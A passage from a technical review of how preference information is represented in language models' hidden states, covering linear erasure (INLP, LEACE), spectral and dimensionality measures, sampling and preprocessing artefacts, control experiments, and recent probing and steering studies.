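Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the vectors and take its weight vector w.
2. Remove from every vector x its component along w, which leaves x − (w·x / w·w)w.
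3. Fit a new classifier to the result, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the more common label.

LEACE, introduced earlier as a method for erasing a label, needs only one pass. It first whitens the data, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It then projects out the directions that are correlated with the label, and finally undoes the whitening. In symbols,

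r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the mean, W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label after whitening. With the mirrored difference vectors, μ is zero and the label has two values, so the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − (w·x / w·m)m,

where m is the mean difference vector and w is the best linear probe. LEACE thus uses w to measure how much to remove but subtracts it along m.

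A small change to the three-axis example shows why INLP and LEACE can remove different numbers of directions. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 1, 0) and the noise variances are still 100, 1 and 1. The best probe divides each component of the mean difference by its noise variance, giving w = (0.01, 1, 0), and is right 84% of the time. INLP removes the component along w, which leaves a mean difference of about (0.99, −0.01, 0). A new probe can still be right 54% of the time, so INLP has to remove another direction. LEACE subtracts along m, which makes the mean difference exactly zero in one step.

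When the noise has the same variance in every direction, w and m are parallel and the two methods agree. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a related result, that removing a steering direction is a special case of LEACE when the data are centred and whitened.

The difference grows with the number of labels. *LEACE* compares the methods on 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT. The averages of 18 classes span at most 17 dimensions around their common mean, so *LEACE* removed 17. INLP removed 360 directions, 18 in each of 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

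The number of rounds INLP takes is therefore a poor measure of how widely information is spread in a model. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings and concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode it. But they had chosen the masculine and feminine words by their position along the single direction from "she" to "he", so that direction was guaranteed to separate the two groups. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing the difference between the two groups' averages in a single projection gives protection comparable to that of 35 INLP rounds.

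For preferences, the number of directions LEACE has to remove becomes informative when the researcher erases the average difference for every context, because it then equals the number of linearly independent rows in M. Removing these directions one at a time and refitting a separate head for each context gives an erasure curve. If four contexts have average differences at right angles to each other, accuracy can fall from 84% to 81%, 76%, 69% and finally 50%. If the differences are identical, accuracy falls to 50% after the first removal. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest a comparable refinement for INLP, in which each round's classifier is trained on examples from only one group, so that the label cannot be recovered within groups.

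### What linear erasure leaves behind

Both methods are designed to remove only the information that a linear classifier can use. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the gender of the gendered words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer was still right 85.0% of the time.

Even when chosen and rejected responses have equal averages, a linear score can help rank them, as He and colleagues point out. Suppose that, along some axis, the chosen response minus the rejected one is +2 in a third of pairs and −1 in the rest. The average difference is zero, so LEACE leaves this axis unchanged and logistic regression gives it no weight. But a head that weights the axis negatively ranks 67% of the pairs correctly. A nonlinear probe could do better, because the first response minus the second is +2 or −1 only when the chosen response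 comes first, and −2 or +1 only when it comes second.

This leftover information matters for a baseline because later training can change the earlier layers and may make a nonlinear pattern linear, so that a reward head can use it. Step 7 should therefore include a nonlinear probe. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a neural network's gradients to erase information that linear methods miss, but this does not reduce the rank of the data, so it does not give a count of directions. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding information from all nonlinear classifiers will, in general, damage the rest of the representation.

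### Changing a direction while the model runs

The first seven steps measure variance and prediction. Step 8 tests causal effect, so it needs an output to observe, but a model without a reward head produces no score. The researcher can instead use the log-probability that the model gives to the chosen response minus the one it gives to the rejected response, or have people compare responses that the model writes with and without the change to its hidden states. In either case, the researcher has to change the hidden states throughout the response, because a change at the last token comes too late to affect the response's probability or its wording.

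The choice of erasure method also affects this test. *LEACE* reports that removing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its text-prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that does not adjust for correlations between features. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. LEACE and the older method both prevent linear classifiers from recovering the label, so the older method's extra increase in error came from removing other useful information. A researcher who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. Erasing at several layers also requires working from the first layer upwards and refitting the eraser at each one, because every change alters the inputs to the layers above.

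The erasure method can change which layer appears to matter. When the same team erased parts of speech from BERT one layer at a time, LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11 and INLP at layer 6. INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions, so its effect may have had little to do with parts of speech. Linear probes for parts of speech work best at layers earlier than 11. The causal test can reasonably start at the layer with the best preference probe, but it should cover the other layers too.

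### What a baseline report should contain

For each layer and token position, a baseline report should give:

- the number of prompts and pairs in each context, and how the researcher chose the contexts;
- the total second moment, the share of the largest eigenvalue, and the squared length of the mean difference as a share of the total;
- the stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank with their formulas, and the decay exponent with its fitting range;
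- held-out accuracy for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and more directions, on both the variance-ordered and the rank-restricted curves, next to the accuracy of an unrestricted probe;
- the length of each context's mean difference, the signed cosines between contexts, and the participation ratio of M;
- the erasure method, the number of directions removed, and the accuracy of new linear and nonlinear probes, both pooled and within each context;
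- the change in the model's output after adding or removing each tested direction, next to the change for a random direction of the same size.

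## Separating real concentration from artefacts

Every number in a baseline report depends on how many comparisons the researcher has, how they prepared the hidden states, and what else differs between chosen and rejected responses. Any of these factors can make preference information look concentrated when it is spread out, or the reverse.

### Spectra from too few comparisons

Take n difference vectors that contain only noise, with variance 1 in each of d dimensions. All d eigenvalues of the true second-moment matrix equal 1, so its participation ratio is d. The researcher has only a sample estimate, the average of δδᵀ over the n vectors. Its eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of a vector, which is about d. Their squares add up to the average of (δᵢ·δⱼ)² over all n² ways of picking two vectors, including the same one twice. Picking the same vector twice happens once in n times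 and gives about d², while two different vectors give d on average. The participation ratio of the sample is therefore about

d² / (d²/n + d) = 1 / (1/n + 1/d).

With d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, this is about 800, so noise that fills the space evenly appears to occupy only about a fifth of its dimensions.

Hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so real noise is not flat. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives a more general rule, which replaces d with the true participation ratio if the vectors have similar lengths. Under this rule, a true ratio of 50 would be measured as about 48 with 1,000 comparisons and about 33 with 100. Comparisons that share a prompt are correlated, so the effective n is smaller than the number of pairs.

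The bias comes from pairing each vector with itself, and the paper's corrected estimator leaves those pairs out. The researchers tested it on the last-token hidden states of Llama 3 for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was much too low, but it still showed roughly which layers had higher dimensionality.

Small samples also exaggerate the largest eigenvalue. For noise with variance 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts a largest sample eigenvalue near (1 + √(d/n))², which is about 9 for 1,000 comparisons in 4,096 dimensions. *EigenTrack* (2025) uses this theory as a null model for language model activations and treats eigenvalues clearly outside the noise range as structure. That test is too weak for preferences, because a high-variance direction may carry no preference information.

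### Directions from too few comparisons

Sampling error has the opposite effect on the matrix M of context averages, where it can make a shared direction look like several separate ones. Suppose that a context's true mean difference m has length 1 and the noise again has variance 1 in each dimension. Averaging n comparisons leaves an error with variance 1/n in each dimension, so the error has an expected squared length of d/n and the estimated mean has one of 1 + d/n. Two independent estimates of m have unrelated errors, so their expected dot product is still 1. Their cosine is therefore about

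1 / (1 + d/n).

The table shows the consequences for d = 4,096. The last column covers four contexts with identical true means, so the correct participation ratio is 1.

| Comparisons per context | Expected cosine between two estimates of the same direction | Participation ratio of four identical contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 1.1 |

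With 100 comparisons per context, four copies of one direction are almost indistinguishable from four directions at right angles. A study with many small contexts could easily mistake noise for diverse preferences.

When the noise is not flat, the total noise variance divided by the squared length of m replaces d in the cosine formula. Even two unrelated averages typically have a cosine of about ±1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio of the noise. The magnitude is 0.016 for flat noise in 4,096 dimensions but 0.22 for noise with a participation ratio of 20. A cosine of 0.2 between two contexts could therefore be strong evidence of a shared direction in one model and no evidence in another.

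Researchers can correct for this by splitting the data in half. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) does so for A/B tests, in which companies try out changes on random groups of customers. Estimating each effect separately on two halves of the customers makes the errors independent. For two contexts a and b, with the comparisons in each split by prompt into halves 1 and 2, the corrected cosine is

½(a₁·b₂ + a₂·b₁) / √((a₁·a₂)(b₁·b₂)).

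Each product combines estimates with independent errors, so the errors cancel on average. The formula is a version of Spearman's 1904 correction for attenuation, and it works only if both products under the root are positive. With 100 comparisons per context, a₁·a₂ has an expected value of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, so it would be negative about 22% of the time. A negative product means the researcher needs more data.

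The PRISM and Community Alignment directions described earlier had a cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for two halves of one population. If the two datasets are about equally noisy, applying the correction roughly gives a cosine of at most about 0.08, so sampling error alone probably does not explain why the directions differ.

The same idea works for the participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* removes noise by taking two measurements of the same matrix and multiplying only entries from different measurements. For M, the two halves of each context's comparisons can serve as the two measurements.

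*Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of how readable the components of language models are, also computes its participation ratios from split halves. One of its training runs produced a model that performed far worse than related models but looked perfectly easy to interpret, because a single component determined each prediction. A low participation ratio could also come from a model that has lost most of the relevant information. The held-out accuracy in a baseline report would reveal this loss.

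### Subtracting the mean

Centring causes the same problem for difference vectors as for the matrix of context averages. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean by default, and when every vector points from the rejected response to the chosen one, this removes the average preference direction. In the earlier three-axis example, centring turns the second moments of 100, 2 and 1 into 100, 1 and 1, so axis 2, which has all the preference information, has the same variance as axis 3, which has none.

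How much centring removes depends on how the researcher arranged the pairs. If the data include a mirrored copy of each pair, or if the order within each pair is random, the mean is already close to zero and centring changes almost nothing. Two teams could run the same software on the same comparisons and find different leading components because only one team always listed the chosen response first. A report should state the order of responses within each pair and whether the analysis subtracted the mean.

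Centring can even reverse a trend. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, trained Qwen3-0.6B at 15 times the normal learning rate and tracked RankMe, one of the spectral measures introduced earlier, on the model's hidden states. Centred RankMe fell by between 5 and 16 in all three runs, but uncentred RankMe rose in two of them, by 14 and 11. In those two runs, a researcher checking whether training had narrowed the representation would have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether the hidden states were centred, which Wang notes is rarely reported in publications.

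### A few very large activations

Some language models have a handful of activations that are hundreds of times larger than the rest. In the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, Wang found that a single direction held 99.5% of the variance at layer 14 of 28, and the effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024. After Wang rescaled every token's hidden state to the same length, the direction of greatest variance held 5.8% and the effective rank was 309. Rescaling made almost no difference at the last layer, where the model had already normalised its hidden states.

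The problem varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model of similar size. In the middle layers of models with such large activations, one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance, while the other models needed hundreds of components. In the models that *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) examined, the largest dimension held 9% of the variance on average, and between 1% and 17% in individual models. A difference in concentration between two models could therefore be mostly due to their outliers.

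Very large activations may distort difference vectors less than raw hidden states. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one such activation on the first token of a text is enough to produce a dominant singular value. That token is in the prompt, which the chosen and rejected responses share. But other tokens can also have very large activations. If the scored token of only one response in a pair is one of these, the difference vector will be enormous, and a few such pairs can dominate the spectrum.

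*Latent Performance Profiling* offers a simple check that clips the five highest-variance dimensions to within three standard deviations of their means and recomputes the spectrum. Another check is to rescale each hidden state before subtracting. If either step greatly changes the participation ratio, the original value mostly reflected the outliers.

Whitening, the rescaling step in LEACE, is a more drastic remedy. It makes the spectrum flat by construction, so the participation ratio is no longer informative. The cosines between contexts remain meaningful, but they can change completely. Suppose the noise variances are 100, 1 and 1, and two contexts have mean differences of (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.9, which suggests a shared preference. But the best linear probe for the first context is right 85% of the time there and only 53% in the second, because the axis the contexts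 share is too noisy to be much use. Whitening turns the mean differences into (0.3, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 1), whose cosine of 0.08 reflects the probe's poor transfer much better.

Whitening needs plenty of data. With 1,000 comparisons in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,096 directions have a sample variance of zero, and whitening would divide by zero. The usual solution is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue, but the results then depend on that constant.

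An improvement after whitening also needs its own control. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used whitening to carry concept directions, such as male to female, from one language to another in 17 models. Whitening beat the unwhitened method in 50.3% of cases. With the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, it did so in 51.0%, so there was no evidence that the models' own directions contributed anything. A team that finds clearer preference directions after whitening should run the same test.

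### What else differs between chosen and rejected responses

More data and careful preprocessing do not remove shared shortcuts, and length is the most familiar of them. In every context where people chose the longer response in 65% of pairs, a probe that detects only length will be right 65% of the time. Headings, lists and bold type cause the same problem.

Differences between the models that wrote the responses are a less obvious source of artefacts. Preference datasets often contain responses from several models of different quality. If a stronger model wrote the chosen response in 70% of pairs and a weaker one wrote the other, a probe can reach 70% accuracy by recognising the stronger model's style. The resulting direction would be consistent across topics but largely useless for ranking two responses from the same model. Testing the probe on pairs in which one model wrote both responses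 reveals whether it has this problem.

Topic is a smaller problem within a pair of responses, because both answer the same prompt, but it matters when comparing contexts. If annotators in one domain rewarded long explanations, that domain may seem to have its own preference direction when only the relationship between length and quality is different.

Preference information may also be concentrated mostly in the opening words of a response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated both responses in every pair to the same fraction of their length, then trained reward models based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the truncated responses. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

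| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Discarding half of each response barely hurt performance, and with the RLHFlow data it helped. The pattern held for responses written by people, so it is not limited to text from language models. The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork data. Training on full responses raised its length-adjusted win rate on a standard chat benchmark from 21.5% to 24.9%, and training on only the first halves raised it to 25.2%. Training on only the first quarters gave 21.1%, which was no improvement.

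Accuracy changed substantially within individual categories, in both directions, which is not visible in the totals. With the Skywork data, cutting responses to 40% lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised it on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. With RLHFlow, removing the second half of the responses raised accuracy on reasoning from 59.8% to 83.7%. Gains that large suggest that the later parts of the responses contained something misleading, but the table gives only one value for each condition, so some of the change may be due to chance.

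An early signal can reflect a real difference in quality. In Qi and colleagues' example, the prompt asks which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger, and the better response gives the right answer in its first sentence. But the experiment can't distinguish such cases from those where the early signal is superficial. Cutting both responses to the same fraction preserves their relative lengths, so a response that was twice as long as the other remains twice as long. The team notes that length, format and emojis may influence judgements of quality but did not control for them. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens would remove the length difference.

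The study also concerns where in the text the preference information lies, which is separate from how many directions it occupies. A researcher can connect the two by computing difference vectors after the first 20, 50 and 100 tokens of each response and comparing them with those for the full response. If the preference direction after 20 tokens closely matches the one for the full response, the measurement mostly describes how responses begin.

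### Null comparisons and controls

Each of the following controls repeats the analysis with one thing changed, and each rules out a different alternative explanation.

| Control | What the researcher does | Alternative it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipped labels | Swaps chosen and rejected at random | The result comes from sample size and the shape of the noise |
| Random response pairs | Subtracts responses to the same prompt, picked without regard to preference | Any two responses would give the same spectrum |
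| Control task | Trains the same probe on arbitrary labels | The probe could learn almost any labelling |
| Length-matched pairs | Keeps only pairs of nearly equal length | The direction encodes length |
| Text-embedding baseline | Trains the same probe on vectors from a separate, general-purpose text model | The result reflects the content of the text, whichever model reads it |
| Held-out contexts | Fits on all contexts but one and tests on that one | The probe relies on cues specific to one context |

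Randomly flipping the signs of the δ vectors gives a natural null for the context matrix M. The flips leave each pair's δδᵀ unchanged, so the null keeps the outliers and uneven variances of the real data, which a formula for flat noise does not. Comparisons from the same prompt are correlated, so they should all flip together. Repeating the random flips several hundred times shows how often chance alone gives a participation ratio as low as the observed one. Flips cannot change the second-moment matrix, so testing its spectrum requires random response pairs. If those give the same spectrum as the preference pairs, the matrix's concentration is a general feature of how responses differ in that model.

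The sign-flip test should also include every choice the researcher made, such as which layer and token position to probe. A baseline with 32 layers and two token positions offers 64 places to fit a probe. On 400 held-out pairs, a probe with no information has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The best of 64 independent probes like this would reach about 56%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but picking the best layer on the test set still overstates accuracy.

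Control tasks check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own flexibility. A linear probe can perfectly fit any labelling of 1,000 linearly independent difference vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so its accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the model represents preferences. Purely random labels are a weak test, because any probe trained on them would score about 50% on held-out pairs. A better control task uses an arbitrary rule that can be learned, such as giving each possible opening word a random score and labelling the response with the higher-scoring opening word as preferred. If the probe learns this rule about as well as it learns real preferences, its success on the preferences is weak evidence about how the model represents them.

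Accuracy may drop on length-matched pairs because the probe relied on length or because those pairs are harder to judge. Fitting a new probe to the matched pairs helps separate these explanations. If the new probe does clearly better than the old one on held-out matched pairs, other preference information was available and the old probe had relied too heavily on length.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* applies some of these controls. It studies which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B chooses, rather than what people prefer. A probe on the model's hidden states predicted the strength of these preferences with a correlation of 0.86, and 0.82 on topics absent from the probe's training data. The same kind of probe on text embeddings reached only 0.35 on new topics, so the subject of a task explains a limited part of the result. However, the embeddings came from a much smaller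 model, which may account for some of the gap. Steering the model along the probe's direction changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17% on closely balanced pairs. Random directions changed it by −0.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

Held-out contexts are a demanding test of whether a direction is general, but they can't show that it represents quality. If people preferred longer responses in every context, a direction that represented only length would pass. The test is therefore most informative on pairs of responses that the researcher has already matched for length, format and the model that wrote them.

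## Preference directions in models that have not been trained as reward models

Researchers have found preference directions in ordinary language models, although few of their studies include all the controls above. Some of these studies use "preference" to mean a person's verdict on two responses to the same prompt, while others use it to mean the model's own choice, such as between solving an equation and writing a story. A reward model has to predict human verdicts, and a model's own choices may not help much with that. For example, knowing that a model always picks mathematics over fiction doesn't help predict which of two proofs a person would find clearer.

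Nearly all the models in these studies had already gone through instruction tuning, and many had gone through RLHF or DPO. They count as untrained only because they had no reward head. A preference direction in such a model may therefore come from earlier preference training rather than from pretraining.

### One direction from 100 comparisons

The simplest way to get a preference direction is to average the difference vectors. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, did this with only 100 comparisons about mathematics and 100 about coding. At each layer and token position they tested, they subtracted the mean hidden state of the rejected responses from that of the chosen ones. They kept the vector with the largest dot product with the mean hidden state of the chosen responses, and rescaled it to the length of that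 mean. Their method, PALRS, adds between 0.2 and 0.8 times this vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model writes its answers, without changing any weights.

The table gives the share of problems that five instruction-tuned models solved on shortened versions of GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Model | Mathematics, unmodified | Mathematics, steered | Coding, unmodified | Coding, steered |
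|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34% | 41% | 38% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 53% | 15% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75% | 77% | 52% | 60% |

The experiment tests causal effect and suggests that one direction per domain is enough to improve the output. The Mistral result is the most relevant to a baseline because its developers used supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. However, the scores come from the best random seed, layer, token position and steering strength in a grid search, and La Cava and Tagarelli do not describe using separate problems to choose these settings. They also did not try random directions of the same length. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting the best-scoring settings.

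Steering reportedly beat DPO on the same 100 comparisons, but DPO seems to have barely changed the models. OLMo's mathematics score with steering was 2.6% higher in relative terms than its score with DPO, which puts the DPO score at about 75%, the same as the unmodified model's. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B on coding gives a DPO score of 78%, which also matches the unmodified model's. DPO training made three passes through the 100 comparisons in batches of at least eight, so it updated the weights at most about 40 times, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

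La Cava and Tagarelli also argue that the individual differences mostly point the same way, which would be direct evidence of concentration. They base this on the small angles between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses in Llama 3.1 8B. But these angles don't measure whether the difference vectors point the same way. Suppose one pair has hidden states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 0), and another has (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, 0). The angle within each pair is about 6°, yet the difference vectors, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are at right angles. Small angles mostly reflect what the two responses have in common, such as their topic and much of their wording. Either of two other measurements would show whether the differences align: the cosines between difference vectors from separate pairs, or the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total second moment.

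Each direction had mixed effects outside its own domain. Steering with the coding direction raised mathematics scores by a relative 4–5% in the three largest models, but lowered them by 10% in Llama 3.2 1B and 8% in Llama 3.2 3B. The two domains may share more preference information in some models than in others. "Preferred" also has a narrow meaning here, because the comparisons mostly reward correct answers. The best layers were between 72% and 88% of the way through each network, later than the middle layers where Chaudhury found most of the effect of instruction tuning.

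### A small head on selected features

Steering experiments don't show how well a few directions predict human verdicts. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by building a reward model on a frozen language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to pick 256 directions, half from features that were active much more often on chosen responses than on rejected ones, and half from features with the opposite pattern. They computed the dot product of the last token's hidden state with each direction, and trained a neural network with 512 hidden units to turn the 256 results into a score. This network has fewer than 1% of the trainable parameters of the reward models they compared it with.

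The team trained on about 1,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA contrasts true answers with false ones, while SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming are about safety. With Gemma-2-9B-it as the language model, SparseRM was more accurate on TruthfulQA than four methods that fine-tune the language model, and it beat most of them on the other two datasets. The team also replaced the selected directions with other inputs:

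| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions are sufficient for prediction, since the full hidden state does hardly any better. But random directions do almost as well as the selected ones. With about 1,000 test pairs per dataset, each accuracy has a sampling error of up to one percentage point, so selection improves accuracy only a little.

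Random directions probably work well because of how hidden states vary in general. A hidden state in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 entries. If the noise were equally large in every dimension, 256 random directions would keep about 7% of the squared length of the mean difference, and a linear head's accuracy would fall from 94.7% on the full hidden state to 67%. On SafeRLHF, it fell only to 93.0%. The hidden states must therefore vary mostly within far fewer than 3,584 dimensions, so that almost any few hundred directions capture most of what they contain. This concentration of variance would help a probe for any label, not only for preferences.

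Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they selected fewer than 256 directions and stopped improving when they selected more. That number depends on how well the selection rule picks directions, and a different rule could reach the same accuracy with fewer, so the result doesn't show that preferences occupy 256 dimensions. They also selected the directions separately for each dataset, so the results don't show whether truthfulness and safety share any directions.

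The SparseRM paper argues that the selected directions matter more when the text changes. In its test, the language model wrote new pairs of answers. Pairs in which SparseRM scored the supposedly better answer lower were discarded, and the language model was trained on the rest with DPO. The resulting models did better than models trained on pairs filtered with the full hidden state, by 1.2 percentage points on SafeRLHF, 0.9 on Red-Teaming and 0.3 on TruthfulQA. These gains are small, and each score is the best of five rounds of training, so they are only weak evidence that the selected directions are more robust.

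### A bottleneck in front of the vocabulary

Lee and In (2026) make the much broader claim in *PALC* that human preferences "concentrate on surprisingly low-dimensional manifolds". A manifold is a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Their method adds a small module to a frozen language model. At every token, the module compresses the hidden state to B numbers and expands these into an adjustment to the score of each word in the vocabulary.

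The claim is based on an experiment that varies B, described in a third-party summary of *PALC*. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5 compared the responses with those of the unmodified model. The table gives the percentage of wins, counting a tie as half a win.

| B | Trainable parameters | Wins against the unmodified model |
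|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.6 million | 53.7% |
| 64 | 2.3 million | 54.7% |
| 256 | 9.2 million | 58.2% |
| 1,024 | 37 million | 56.5% |
| 4,096 | 148 million | 18.3% |

The result for B = 16 may not reflect a real improvement. The percentages in the main comparisons all fit a total of 300 judgements, which would give a standard error of nearly three percentage points. If the sweep used the same number, 53.7% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from no improvement, and most of the differences between B = 16 and B = 1,024 could be due to chance.

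The collapse at 4,096 is too large to be chance, but it isn't good evidence about preferences. A module with a wide bottleneck can represent everything a narrower one can, so it must have failed because of how it was trained. The summary attributes this to overfitting. The loss also lacks the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may have made large modules unstable.

Even a clear success with B = 16 would show only that 16 dimensions are enough for some improvement. Hundreds of other directions that the module did not use might contain the same information. With B = 256, the module won only 41.2% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO, counting ties as half. DPO may have used preference information that the module did not, or the module may be a less effective way to change a model's output.

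Testing whether the directions are necessary would require removing them. La Cava and Tagarelli decided against this because chosen and rejected responses often differ in only a few key tokens, so removing the direction between them could disrupt the model's output. That is a good reason not to use removal to improve a model, but it doesn't rule out removing directions from stored hidden states for a test that doesn't use the model's output.

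### The model's own choices

Choices are easier to collect from a model than from people, so studies of a model's own preferences can cover more situations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model completed. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They used the choices to estimate a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model picks more often. They then fitted a linear probe to predict this utility from the hidden state at the end of the task's text.

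| Model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The Gemma results closely match those of the project's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. The new study replaced that report's small text-embedding model with an 8-billion-parameter one, and the probes on both language models still outperformed the larger embedding model.

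The probe's direction also separates true statements from false ones, although the probe was trained only on choices between tasks. True statements scored higher by an average of 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed, a random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen. People usually prefer true answers too, so this may link the models' preferences to human ones. A direct test would apply the probe to pairs of responses that people have compared.

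A probe for choices could be detecting a description of the task, such as "this is harmful", rather than the model's evaluation of it. Gilg and colleagues tested this by instructing Gemma to play an evil character. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics and gave the model conversations in which it had already begun to comply. Under the default persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 higher. A probe on the text embeddings of the same conversations still scored the harmful tasks 1.01 lower, so the wording of the conversations doesn't easily explain the reversal.

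Steering had a large effect on which of two tasks Gemma chose. The team added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, scaling it to at most 6% of the average length of a hidden state. The probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.01 when they subtracted the direction from its tokens to 0.99 when they added it. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The test has two minor flaws. Of the 150 pairs, 38 contained a task that the team had also used to choose the layer, and the team chose the range of strengths after looking at the results. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to either flaw.

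The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, and the difference is probably mostly due to the layer. That experiment used the probe's direction from layer 31, near the layer where probes predict best, but Gilg and colleagues found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26, with a peak at 23. By layer 31, much of Gemma's choice may already be determined. A baseline that tested causal effect only at the layer with the best probe would have badly underestimated this direction's effect.

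### Sharing between personas

Each of these probes has one direction by construction, so high accuracy alone is no evidence of concentration. Comparing personas is more informative because each persona can serve as a context. Gilg and colleagues used seven personas, including the default assistant and the evil persona. If the assistant's probe only predicted what the assistant would like, its scores should correlate with another persona's utilities about as well as the assistant's own utilities do. The assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's utilities, but the assistant's probe, applied to hidden states from the evil persona, had a correlation of 0.24 with them. In all 42 combinations of one persona for training and another for testing, the probe's scores correlated better with the test persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did.

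The assistant's direction also controlled the choices of the other personas. Steering moved the average probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95. In open-ended conversation, adding the direction appeared to make the evil character more evil and a contrarian more contrarian. The direction therefore seems to represent whatever the current persona favours, rather than a fixed set of preferences.

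It is less clear how much the personas share. A conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the preprint's weaker claim, that some information transfers, fits the evidence better. The probe's correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities means that it accounts for about 6% of their variation. In the earlier report, which used different character descriptions, the default persona's probe had a correlation of −0.16 when applied to a sadist persona, while a probe trained on a villain persona reached 0.68.

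The earlier report also varied the number of personas in the training data while keeping the number of tasks at 2,000. Going from one persona to three raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.67. This would be expected if the personas' directions partly overlap, since averaging over several personas strengthens what they share. The participation ratio of the seven personas' directions, together with the signs of their cosines, would measure this overlap more precisely.

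### Before and after instruction tuning

The earlier report includes one of the few comparisons with a model that had no instruction tuning. It used probes fitted to hidden states from the pre-trained version of Gemma-3-27B, with the utilities of the instruction-tuned version as labels. On topics left out of the probes' training, the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.35 for the small embedding model. The pre-trained model thus contained a good deal of information about the preferences that the instruction-tuned version later showed. The gap between the pre-trained and instruction-tuned models was largest for harmful requests, security and law, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding, mostly areas that developers target in later training.

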